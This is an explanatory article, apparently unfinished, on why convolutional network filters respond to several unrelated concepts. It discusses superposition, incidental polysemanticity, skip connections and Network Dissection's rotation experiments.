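# Why feature maps in convolutional networks look chaotic, and attempts to give each filter one meaning

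## Filters, feature maps and the claim that they look chaotic

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly to recognise what is in an image. It passes the image through a stack of layers, and each layer applies a set of small pattern detectors, called filters, at every position of its input. One way to study such a network is to work out what each filter detects. Filters in the layers nearest the image often detect something simple, such as an edge or a patch of colour. In higher layers, further from the image, a single filter may respond to both a cat's head and its legs, so no single name fits it. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to train networks in which each filter has one meaning, or to split the mixed filters of networks that are already trained. Others look for meaning in combinations of filters rather than in single ones.

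### How a filter produces a feature map

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays this grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, then shifts the grid along and repeats. Deep learning researchers call this operation convolution, although it is technically cross-correlation.

*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with an image of six rows and eight columns. White pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0, and the middle four columns are black. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, so at each position it subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one. All six rows are the same, and each gives the result in the second line below. The third line adds a step that most networks apply next.

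```
image row:       1   1   0   0   0   0   1   1
after filter:      0   1   0   0   0  -1   0
after ReLU:        0   1   0   0   0   0   0
```

The filter gives 0 where two neighbours are equal, 1 where white turns to black and −1 where black turns to white. The grid of results, here six rows by seven columns, is the filter's feature map. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number in the map with zero. An activation is one number in the map, usually after ReLU. With the −1 gone, the filter detects only vertical edges with white on their left. If the same image is turned on its side, the map is zero everywhere.

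The weights can be learned instead of chosen by hand. In the same chapter, the filter starts with random weights, and a training procedure repeatedly compares its output with the correct map and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After ten rounds, one run arrived at 1.04 and −0.93, close to the original 1 and −1. When a classifier is trained, however, there is no correct map for any filter. The error is calculated from the final answer ("cat" or "not cat"), so training can produce any set of filters that makes the answer right, whether or not a person could name what each one detects.

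A colour image is a stack of three grids, one each for red, green and blue, and each grid is called a channel. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 feature maps, which become the 256 input channels of the next layer. *Convolutions*, a set of lecture slides by Fleuret, explains that a filter spans all the input channels and slides only across rows and columns, so it produces a single flat map. A filter that covers three by three positions of a 256-channel input therefore has 2,304 weights, and each activation is one sum over all of them. A large sum can come from one group of channels in one image and from a different group in another.

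The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can influence it. For the two-weight filter this is two pixels. Stacking layers widens it: with two layers of 2 × 2 filters, one number in the second map depends on four numbers in the first, and through them on nine pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer *l* has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time, the width of the field is

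$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

which for the two small layers gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the side of a nine-pixel square. For the last map of VGG-16, a standard classifier of 2014, the width comes to 212 pixels, and for ResNet-50, of 2015, to 483. In the most recent networks they covered, the field usually takes in the whole image.

These figures are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the result through more paths, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical area. Neighbouring activations still share most of their input. One step across the last map of VGG-16 corresponds to 32 pixels in the image, so two adjacent theoretical fields share 180 of their 212 pixel columns, and one cat's head can easily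 raise several adjacent activations at once. This overlap causes some of the smearing in high-layer maps, regardless of what the filter means.

### What Zhang and colleagues claimed

Quanshi Zhang, first at the University of California, Los Angeles, and later at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made the mixed filter the starting point of a series of papers. An early one, *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017), described the feature maps of ordinary networks as "chaotic" and gave the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) gave the better-known example of a high-layer filter that may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat, and said that such mixtures make a network much harder to interpret. A survey, *Visual Interpretability for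 Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), used the head and the tail of an object. Zhang made the claim most bluntly on a January 2019 slide in *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*: "In traditional CNNs, feature maps of a filter are usually chaotic."

One good example is enough to show that a filter *may* mix a head with legs, but showing that feature maps are *usually* chaotic requires counting over many filters, with a rule for deciding which ones qualify. The pictures offered with the claim only illustrate it. The slide shows the maps of three filters, and the first figure of the cat paper compares one filter's maps from an ordinary network with one filter's maps from the modified network that the paper proposes. Neither picture comes with the share of filters that mix patterns or an explanation of how its filters were chosen. The slides do contain some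 percentages (90% of a network's information interpretable, of which 83 points are object parts and 7 are textures), but these follow an "e.g." and are examples of what Zhang would like to be able to say about a network, not measurements.

The claim also applies to fewer networks than its wording suggests. The cat paper used AlexNet and three VGG networks, all from the first half of the 2010s. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks such as ResNet-50 because their skip connections add the maps of an earlier layer to those of a later one. After this addition, a single map contains the output of several filters, so its chaotic look is no longer evidence about any one of them.

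### Three ways for a map to look scattered

At least three things can cause bright spots all over a feature map, so its filter doesn't necessarily have several meanings.

The edge filter above is active at six positions, one in each row, and its meaning is clear. A filter for fur would be active all over a cat, and a filter for eyes would be active twice. Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape which recurs across an object is more likely to be a low-level texture than a part, and they would prefer separate filters for the left and right eyes. That assumption suits their filter loss, a training penalty that pushes each filter towards a single object part. But it is too strict as a test of meaning, because people can easily understand a filter that responds to both eyes.

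Weak activations can appear around strong ones because ReLU removes negative numbers but keeps small positive ones. If a row of pixels darkens slowly and then sharply, with values 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the edge filter outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. A picture that coloured every non-zero value alike would show three equal responses, although only the 0.7 marks a clear edge and the two 0.1s mark slight darkening. In a high layer, a partial match can have the same effect, such as when a dog's ear weakly activates a filter for cats' ears.

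*Unrelated concepts.* The filter responds strongly to a cat's head and to its legs, and no description simpler than "head or legs" covers both. Only this case is polysemanticity. It is possible because the filter sums over its input channels, and those channels don't have to be related. One proposed reason that training produces such filters is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has channels.

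A single feature map seldom shows which of the three is at work. To find out, one has to check what lies beneath each bright spot in many images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tried to automate this sorting in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*. They divide the peaks of a filter's map into object parts, textures and background noise, and they recognise a part by its neighbours. If a peak marks a horse's ear, other filters should mark nearby parts such as the face, at roughly the same distance and direction in every image. Activations that fit no such arrangement go into a leftover class. This separates a filter with two part patterns from a filter with one part and a lot of clutter. It does not exactly separate strong peaks from weak ones, because a strong peak without steady neighbours counts as leftover and a faint one with steady neighbours counts as a part.

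A filter is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts and *monosemantic* if it responds to one. A concept is something a person can name or recognise in images, such as an object part, a texture or a colour. A *disentangled filter* is one that somebody has trained or modified to respond to one concept. Researchers who study generative models, which produce images instead of classifying them, use "disentangled" for a statistical property of a model's internal code, in which each number controls one independent factor of variation, such as the pose of a face or the lighting. A filter that responds only to cats' heads is disentangled in the first sense even if its activations rise and fall with those of many other filters.

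The word "unrelated" is debatable. The horse's head and neck adjoin, and Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2019) accept in *Interpretable CNNs*, a longer version of the cat paper, that a part learned by one of their own filters may have no name and may be the joint between two parts. By that standard, a filter centred on the place where the head meets the neck has one meaning. The cat's head and legs are a better example because they lie apart. But a filter for furry outlines would be active on both, and someone who could choose only from the labels "head" and "legs" would record two concepts.

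### Showing the strongest activations, or all of them

Published pictures of what filters detect often look far tidier than the word "chaotic" suggests. Many come from gradient-based visualisation, which Zhang and Zhu describe as computing how a chosen unit's score would change with each pixel, then using this to estimate the image that gives the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues object in the 2019 paper that such methods usually show only a filter's strongest activations, and that the result would be chaotic if they showed what causes all of them. They raise the same point about David Bau and colleagues, who analysed only the top 0.5% of each filter's activations. The 2017 explanatory-graph paper put the objection a little differently, arguing that a filter that responds to several patterns has a separate peak for each, and that a method that climbs towards a high score ends up on one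 peak, so the picture shows only that pattern.

An invented example shows the effect. A filter gives activations of about 10 on cats' heads, 5 on cats' legs and 1 on scraps of carpet. A picture that keeps only values above 8 shows just the heads, so the filter looks monosemantic. For the same filter, a threshold of 4 lets the picture show legs as well, and removing the threshold adds the carpet.

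The omitted activations matter because the network uses them. Later layers take weighted sums of the whole map, including its weak values. If a layer sums the map with equal weights, forty activations of 1 contribute four times as much as a single activation of 10. This is why Zhang set the goal, in the slides, of explaining most of the information in a network, "e.g. 70%--90%", and not only the salient part. An explanation based only on the strongest activations could correctly identify what activates a filter most and still leave out much of the information the filter passes on.

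The objection is a good reason not to call a filter monosemantic based only on its top activations, since these can hide a second meaning. It is weaker as evidence that filters are polysemantic, because showing all activations also includes the partial matches and repeated patterns described above, which would clutter the map of even a filter with a single meaning.

Zhang's own tidy pictures also leave out some activations. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues evaluate and visualise each filter's map after applying ReLU and a mask that keeps activations near the map's highest peak and sets distant ones to zero. Unlike a limit applied only for display, the mask is part of the modified network, so later layers never receive the discarded activations. But a filter that still responded to both head and legs before the mask could show only one of them after it, so a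 tidy masked map doesn't prove that the filter itself has one meaning.

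## Why one filter comes to respond to several things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that one filter in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper calls this filter 4e:55, after its layer and its number within the layer, and uses it as its example of a polysemantic unit.

The evidence that filter 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars comes from feature visualisation, a gradient-based search for an image that activates a filter as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal and not a coincidence in the photographs. The pictures also count against the idea that the filter detects only some subtle shape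 shared by cats and cars, because they should then show that shape rather than recognisable whiskers and bodywork. Zhang and colleagues objected that such pictures show only a filter's strongest activations, but this matters little here because both cats and cars appear anyway.

The case for 4e:55 is still weaker than for some other filters in the same network. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the filters that detect curves, including tests with artificial curves, rotated photographs, and replacement weights they wrote by hand based on their account of how the filters work. For 4e:55 they rely on the pictures and on an earlier article, *Feature Visualization* (2017). That article, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes, describes what appears to be the same filter as responding to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. The two descriptions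 agree about animals and cars but not about legs, so the number of meanings attributed to a filter depends partly on who describes it.

A filter can also respond to several different-looking things and still have one meaning. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths over three layers, then combines them in filters that respond to either. Olah and colleagues call such a filter multifaceted but not polysemantic. The distinction matters for tracing how a network reaches its answer, because if a filter with five unrelated meanings feeds another filter with five, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

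### Training does not reward clean filters

A filter can come to respond to several things partly because training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures only how wrong the final outputs are. Two networks that always give the same outputs have the same loss, even if every filter in one responds to a single thing and every filter in the other responds to several.

It is easy to build such a pair if a layer has no ReLU. Let *h* be the list of activations at one position, one number per channel, and let the next layer multiply it by a matrix of weights *W*. Now mix the channels with any invertible matrix *M*, such as a rotation, and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse of *M*:

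$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh$$

The next layer receives exactly what it received before, although every channel may now be a blend of the old ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. It also holds for a convolutional layer if the same mixing applies at every position.

Suppose one channel has the value 1 when there is a cat and a second has the value 1 when there is a car. The second line below shows the pair rotated by 45 degrees, and the third shows the rotated values after a ReLU.

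```
                  cat only       car only       both
clean channels    1, 0           0, 1           1, 1
rotated           0.71, 0.71    -0.71, 0.71     0, 1.41
after ReLU        0.71, 0.71     0, 0.71        0, 1.41
```

In the second line, both channels react to both animals and vehicles, but no information is lost. The next layer can detect a cat by weighting each channel by 0.71 and adding the results, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a car. With the ReLU in place, the same weights give 0.5 for a car, half the value for a cat. Weights of 1.41 and 0 would remove that error, but then the next layer would miss any cat that has a car beside it.

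ReLU sets negative values to zero in each channel separately, so the channel axes are no longer interchangeable with rotated versions of themselves. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. This gives some reason to treat a filter in a layer with ReLU as a natural unit of meaning, a reason that doesn't apply to an arbitrary weighted combination of channels.

A ReLU encourages each hidden unit to respond to one thing only to the extent that the network makes use of the ReLU. In one of their toy models, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer, although the task did not need one. When they also gave the hidden units an adjustable offset, training raised the offsets until the units were always positive, so the ReLU had no effect. For a better test, they trained a network with 100 inputs and 40 hidden units to output the absolute value of each input, which does require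 a ReLU. When the inputs were often non-zero, each hidden unit ended up serving a single input. When non-zero inputs were rare, many units served several, so a privileged basis encourages units to serve one input each but does not guarantee it.

Concepts also tend to align with single channels in real vision networks. Olah and colleagues found single filters for curves in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, which would be unlikely if training placed concepts along arbitrary directions. They describe this evidence as anecdotal. David Bau and colleagues tested the alignment directly. When they rotated the channels of a trained network, fewer channels matched a labelled concept.

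The symmetry argument explains why training can leave filters mixed, but not why it produces any particular mixture. It also means that a mixed filter doesn't prove the layer has too few dimensions for its concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45-degree rotation like the one above to show that two units can both be polysemantic even when the layer has a separate dimension for each concept.

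### Superposition: more concepts than channels

The best-known explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than a layer has channels. A layer with 256 channels has only 256 directions at right angles to one another. If the network benefits from detecting thousands of things, it can give each its own direction only by letting the directions overlap, and most filters then contribute to several of them. The overlap can be small, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of channels.

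Elhage and colleagues studied it in a very small network that has to squeeze a list of *n* features through a hidden layer of *m* units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover the list. In their model a feature is simply one input number, which stands for something like "there is a floppy ear here". The hidden layer is *h* = *Wx*, and the output is

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

where *b* is an offset for each output. Column *i* of *W* is the direction that feature *i* occupies in the hidden layer. The loss is the squared difference between *x* and *x'*, weighted by how important each feature is. The experimenters also control how often each feature is present.

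The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden unit. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when present. The unit computes *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network reconstructs *x*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *x*₂ as ReLU(−*h*).

| Cat (*x*₁) | Car (*x*₂) | Probability | *h* | Read back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
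| 1 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network fails only when a cat and a car appear together, because they cancel out and it outputs 0 for both. The expected error is therefore 2*p*². If the unit responded only to cats and the network always answered 0 for cars, the error would be 1 whenever there was a car, or *p* on average. Sharing is better when 2*p*² is less than *p*, so when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

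That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network that ignores cars could lower its expected error to *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0475 at *p* = 0.05, by always outputting their average, *p*, instead of 0. Sharing then gives a lower error only when *p* is below one third. For rare features, this correction makes almost no difference.

The gain from sharing depends on the ReLU at the output. When only a car is present, *h* is −1, and the ReLU turns the false reading of "minus one cat" into zero. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best readout without a ReLU leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The total error for both features is then *p*(1 − *p*), the same as when the unit represents only cats and the readout for cars is always the average.

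The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved in line with this arithmetic. With five features and two hidden units, a network trained on features that were usually present represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. A network trained on rare features stored all five. When the features were equally important and each was present 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. For two features and one unit, they varied the rarity of the features and the importance of the second one, and trained ten networks at each setting. The second feature was not represented, was stored in superposition, or was the only feature the unit represented, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

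They also measured what share of a dimension each feature occupies:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and the hat means it is scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and the cat and the car in the table score 1/2 each. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the scores clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Each of these matches a regular arrangement, such as a triangle or a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this regularity is specific to the toy model.

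### Which concepts would share a filter

Sharing a filter causes no problem until the features appear together, so superposition should be more common between features that rarely do. Elhage and colleagues tested this by making some features always occur together and others never. The features that interfered were those that never occurred together. The network tended to place features that did occur together at right angles. If there was no room for that, it placed them close together, and with still less room it merged them into a single feature that stood for their combination.

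Superposition explains 4e:55's response to both cats and car fronts much better than its response to both cat faces and cat legs. Cats and car fronts seldom appear in the same photograph, so they are good candidates for superposition. Cat faces and cat legs often appear together, as do the head and legs that Zhang and colleagues complained about. A filter that responds to both head and legs could be a merged "cat" feature rather than a case of superposition.

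Unlike a real filter, the hidden unit in the table has no ReLU, so it can distinguish a car from a cat by sign. In a real feature map, ReLU would turn the car's −1 into 0, and the filter would no longer respond to the car. A filter that responds to both has to be positive for both, so the next layer needs other channels to tell them apart.

An invented layer with two channels after ReLU can do this for three concepts. A cat activates the first channel, a car activates the second, and a dog activates both, always with the value 1. The next layer can then use these readouts:

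- cat: ReLU(first − second)
- car: ReLU(second − first)
- dog: ReLU(first + second − 1)

Suppose one channel responds to cats and dogs, and another responds to cars and dogs. If only one of the three objects is in view, the network can identify it, because a cat activates only the first channel, a car activates only the second, and a dog activates both. But a cat next to a car also activates both channels, so the network reports a dog. Someone looking at just one of the feature maps couldn't tell which object was present, though they usually could by looking at both.

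Features can share a filter unequally. In the absolute-value network, many hidden units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations nearly all came from the main feature, while the weaker ones came from a mixture. This partly supports Zhang's objection to pictures that show only the strongest activations, because such a filter would seem to respond to only one feature. It also means that some faint spots in a feature map could come from a second feature rather than a partial match with the first.

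### Evidence for superposition in vision networks

The most direct evidence comes from InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in layer mixed4c. It responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over a number of filters that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected another clean car detector there. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, difficulty in distinguishing them can't explain the mixture. They conclude that the mixing is "in some sense, deliberate" and that it saves filters for more important tasks.

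The weights support the first half of that argument, but the second half, about saving filters, is an interpretation. Confirming it would require showing that the next layer stores more features than it has channels. This is easy in the toy model, because the experimenters choose the features. In a trained network, as Shi and colleagues stress, the features are unknown, and researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions before they can test whether the directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders are one way to estimate them. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks.

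Newer work has found more mixed filters without settling their cause. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Channel 1660 in its penultimate layer responds to parts of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They calculated how much each channel in the layer below contributes to it, once for photographs of clocks and once for cauliflowers. They then compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the contributions are in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated.

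The result was 0.47, just under the limit of 0.5 below which Hesse and colleagues count a channel as polysemantic. Clocks and cauliflowers reach channel 1660 through partly different inputs, as one would expect if a sum over the channels below joins two unrelated patterns, but the inputs still overlap considerably. Hesse and colleagues mention rotated axes and superposition as possible causes. Their measurement can't distinguish between them, because either one would send different inputs into the same channel.

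Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored whole layers of a ResNet-50. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and measured how cleanly these fell into separate groups with different names. Channels in the last stage scored higher than those in the stage before. Gupta and Kumar attribute this to superposition, but the score measures only how mixed a channel is, not whether the layer has too few channels for the features it represents.

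Their numbers are also weak evidence for the rise with depth, though the rise may be real. They judged one part of the score, the separation between groups, against a random baseline made by rotating the numerical descriptions of the patches. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the groups should be just as separate afterwards, yet they report that the real and rotated data were perfectly distinguishable in the last stage. For the full score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they report 0.599 for that stage in the text and 0.987 in the table.

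### Accidents at the start of training

A layer can produce mixed filters even when it has enough filters to give each concept its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed this with theory and experiments in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and they call the result incidental polysemanticity. Training begins with random weights, so some filters happen to respond slightly to a given concept from the start, and training strengthens these responses. If one filter starts out responding slightly to two unrelated concepts, training can strengthen both responses, and the filter stays mixed even though other filters are unused.

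Two concepts could end up on the same filter by chance. Suppose each of 100 concepts is assigned at random to one of 1,000 filters. There are 4,950 pairs of concepts, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a filter, so about five pairs can be expected to share one, even with ten filters for every concept. Reducing the expected number to one would take 4,950 filters. Real training isn't this random, but the example shows why having moderately more filters than concepts doesn't make collisions unlikely.

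According to Lecomte and colleagues, regularisation and noise in the activations can both lead to these accidents. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the loss to keep some quantity small. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, could *remove* superposition from their toy models by penalising the sum of the hidden activations, though this raised the loss. The two results concern different situations. Where features outnumber units, a penalty on activations can favour dropping the less important features, which leaves fewer to share the units. Where there are units to spare, a penalty can favour concentrating each feature in a single unit, and two features may then end up in the same one.

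The starting point of training can matter even when the task and the network stay the same. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes a toy network whose units had a negative offset, on average, at the start of training. This network reached a lower loss than the paper's best network trained with a penalty on activations, and its units were about as clean. So at least in that toy network, training can reach cleaner or more mixed solutions of similar quality, depending partly on where it starts.

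If accidents were the main cause in real networks, mixed filters would be easier to remove, because they wouldn't help the network. If superposition were the main cause, cleaner filters would reduce accuracy unless the layer also became wider. Training the same classifier several times from different random weights could help distinguish the two causes. Accidental pairs should change from run to run, while superposition should produce some of the same pairs again, because which concepts rarely appear together depends on the photographs and not on the starting weights. Elhage and colleagues saw such regularities in their toy models.

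The question is open for large image classifiers. Lecomte and colleagues call for research measuring how much performance depends on polysemanticity in networks trained on real tasks. The car circuit in InceptionV1 doesn't rule out an accident either. It shows a clean signal becoming mixed at the next layer, but several dog filters there could have responded slightly to cars from the beginning, and training could have strengthened that response.

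### Skip connections

Skip connections, which led Zhang and colleagues to leave out residual networks, can produce a feature map that responds to several things even if each filter contributing to it detects only one. They add maps channel by channel, so if an earlier filter detects cats' heads and a later filter with the same channel number detects wheels, the summed map responds to both.

ResNet-50 adds maps in this way many times. Its last stage has three blocks, and each block adds its output to the maps it received. The first block also passes its input through an extra set of filters, because the number of channels changes there. A single map at the end of the stage therefore combines the outputs of four filters, with a ReLU after each addition. If Gupta and Kumar took their scores at the end of each stage, as their layer labels suggest, a high score doesn't show that any one filter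 is polysemantic.

Addition doesn't always mix concepts, because a later filter can sharpen the response of an earlier one. For example, it can add to the response where there is a cat's head and subtract from it where there is only something similar. But a block that detects something new has to add it to one of the existing channels, and all 2,048 of them may already be in use, so skip connections could make a shortage of channels worse. This is an inference from the design, and testing it would require training comparable networks with and without skip connections.

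In transformers, the networks behind most language models, the sum that skip connections carry from layer to layer has no ReLU of its own. Elhage and colleagues give this sum as an example of a representation without a privileged basis, meaning that its individual channels have no special status. ResNet-50 differs because it applies ReLU to each channel after every addition, so rotating the representation would change the result.

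Additive skip connections cannot explain the cat and car filter, because InceptionV1 has none. It places the outputs of parallel filters side by side as separate channels. AlexNet and the VGG networks have no parallel paths to add together, so the mixed filters that Zhang and colleagues reported there must also have another cause. In a residual network, one can check whether a filter is itself mixed by recording its output just before the addition. If that output already responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, the filter is mixed, but if it responds only to clocks, the response to cauliflowers came through the skip connection.

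## Matching filters to labelled concepts, and rotating the axes

If training often leaves filters mixed, a single filter may be no easier to name than an arbitrary combination of filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on labelled images in *Network Dissection* and concluded that single filters are easier to name.

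### Random directions that look meaningful

A direction in a layer is a weighted combination of its channels, and a single filter is a direction with only one non-zero weight. To find out what a direction responds to, Szegedy and colleagues summed each image's activations using the direction's weights and kept the images with the highest totals. They did this for single units and for directions with random weights, first in a network that classifies handwritten digits and then in AlexNet.

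Single units and random directions both gave rows of images with something in common. For the digits, they described one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. They concluded that the layer's whole space of activations carries the meaning, and that single units have no special role in it.

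Their evidence was the rows of pictures. They did not have people rate the rows, score them, or count how many directions gave a coherent one, so only a large difference would have shown up. One would also expect almost any direction to give a coherent row, because similar images tend to produce similar activations in a high layer and so get similar totals whatever the weights are. If a photograph of a white dog scores highest in a random direction, other white dogs will probably score nearly as high. Szegedy and colleagues add that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on all the other images.

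### How Network Dissection scores a filter

Bau and colleagues calculated a score over a whole dataset instead of inspecting top images. They built the dataset, called Broden, by merging five collections of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

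The procedure for one filter has six steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the label image, filling in the new pixels by interpolating between the original values.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
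5. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of each concept.
6. Give the filter the label of the best-matching concept, and count it as a detector if the match scores above 0.04.

The score in the last two steps is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For filter *k* and concept *c* it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

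where $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels in image *x* and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category, such as "object" or "colour". To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that its filters detect. They call these unique detectors, and ten filters for dogs add only one to the total.

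Suppose a filter has 200 marked pixels, a concept has 2,000 labelled pixels, and 150 pixels are in both. Together they cover 200 + 2,000 − 150 = 2,050 pixels, so the IoU is 150/2,050, or 0.073. The filter passes the limit of 0.04 but would fail the limit of 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used for object parts. Three quarters of its marked pixels are on the concept, but they cover only 7.5% of it. Even if all 200 were on the concept, the IoU would be 0.1.

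A filter can also pass the 0.04 threshold while having a second meaning. In the same example, an overlap of 85 pixels would be enough to pass, and the other 115 marked pixels could all lie on something unrelated.

The fixed threshold limits which concepts can match. If the marks cover 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers more than 12.5% of them, the IoU cannot reach 0.04 even if every marked pixel falls within the concept. The exact limit varies by category because the sums leave out some images, but very common colours and backgrounds are harder to match.

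A filter with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied a later form of the method to a VGG-16 network that classifies scenes. They kept the top 1% of activations and used a segmentation model to label 1,825 concepts. The filter that best matched airplanes had an IoU of only 0.09, but a simple cut-off on its highest activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

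In the 2017 work, Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels fitted. Raters saw 15 images with a filter's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels are much less reliable for the early layers, where Broden has few suitable words for what the filters detect.

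### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues compared single filters with random directions, using the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They applied one random rotation of the 256-dimensional space to the activations at every position. Each rotated channel was a weighted sum of all 256 original channels, with weights typically about one sixteenth in magnitude. They scored the rotated channels in the same way as the originals.

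The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, it should have matched about as many as before. Partial rotations gave counts in between, which fell as the rotation grew.

In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the top layers of a scene classifier to check that a rotated layer is just as useful to the network. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the unrotated layer and to 51.7% with the rotated one. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on the objects in ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more.

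The longer version also helps explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. One of the rotated channels matched heads, and the images that activated it most strongly looked highly consistent. Over the whole dataset, however, its IoU was lower than that of the best single filter for heads. A random direction can therefore produce a convincing row of pictures and still match the concept poorly in other images. The two sets of observations are compatible, but the 2013 pictures are not enough to support the conclusion that single units have no special role.

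The advantage of single filters also depends on the network's design. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on a ResNet-50 and on two networks without an activation function after the skip connections: a modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Rotation did not lower the share of interpretable units in the two networks without the activation function. This fits the idea that ReLU ties concepts to single channels. The 2017 result therefore gives no reason to prefer single channels in a network like ConvNeXt.

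Even where single filters are easier to interpret than random directions, some other set of directions may be easier still. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs. They used K-means clustering, which groups images with similar activations, to find 256 directions, as many as the layer has channels. They used a second image model to measure how similar the five images that most strongly activated each direction were to one another. The directions found by clustering scored higher than the single channels.

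That gain may come partly from the method itself, because the clustering looks for images that the layer already treats alike. But the directions also did better when Klindt and colleagues tested them on images with less extreme activations. In the layer they chose, their automatic measure agrees moderately well with human judgement, but the agreement is weaker in the higher layers that Zhang's complaint is about.

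### Width and training

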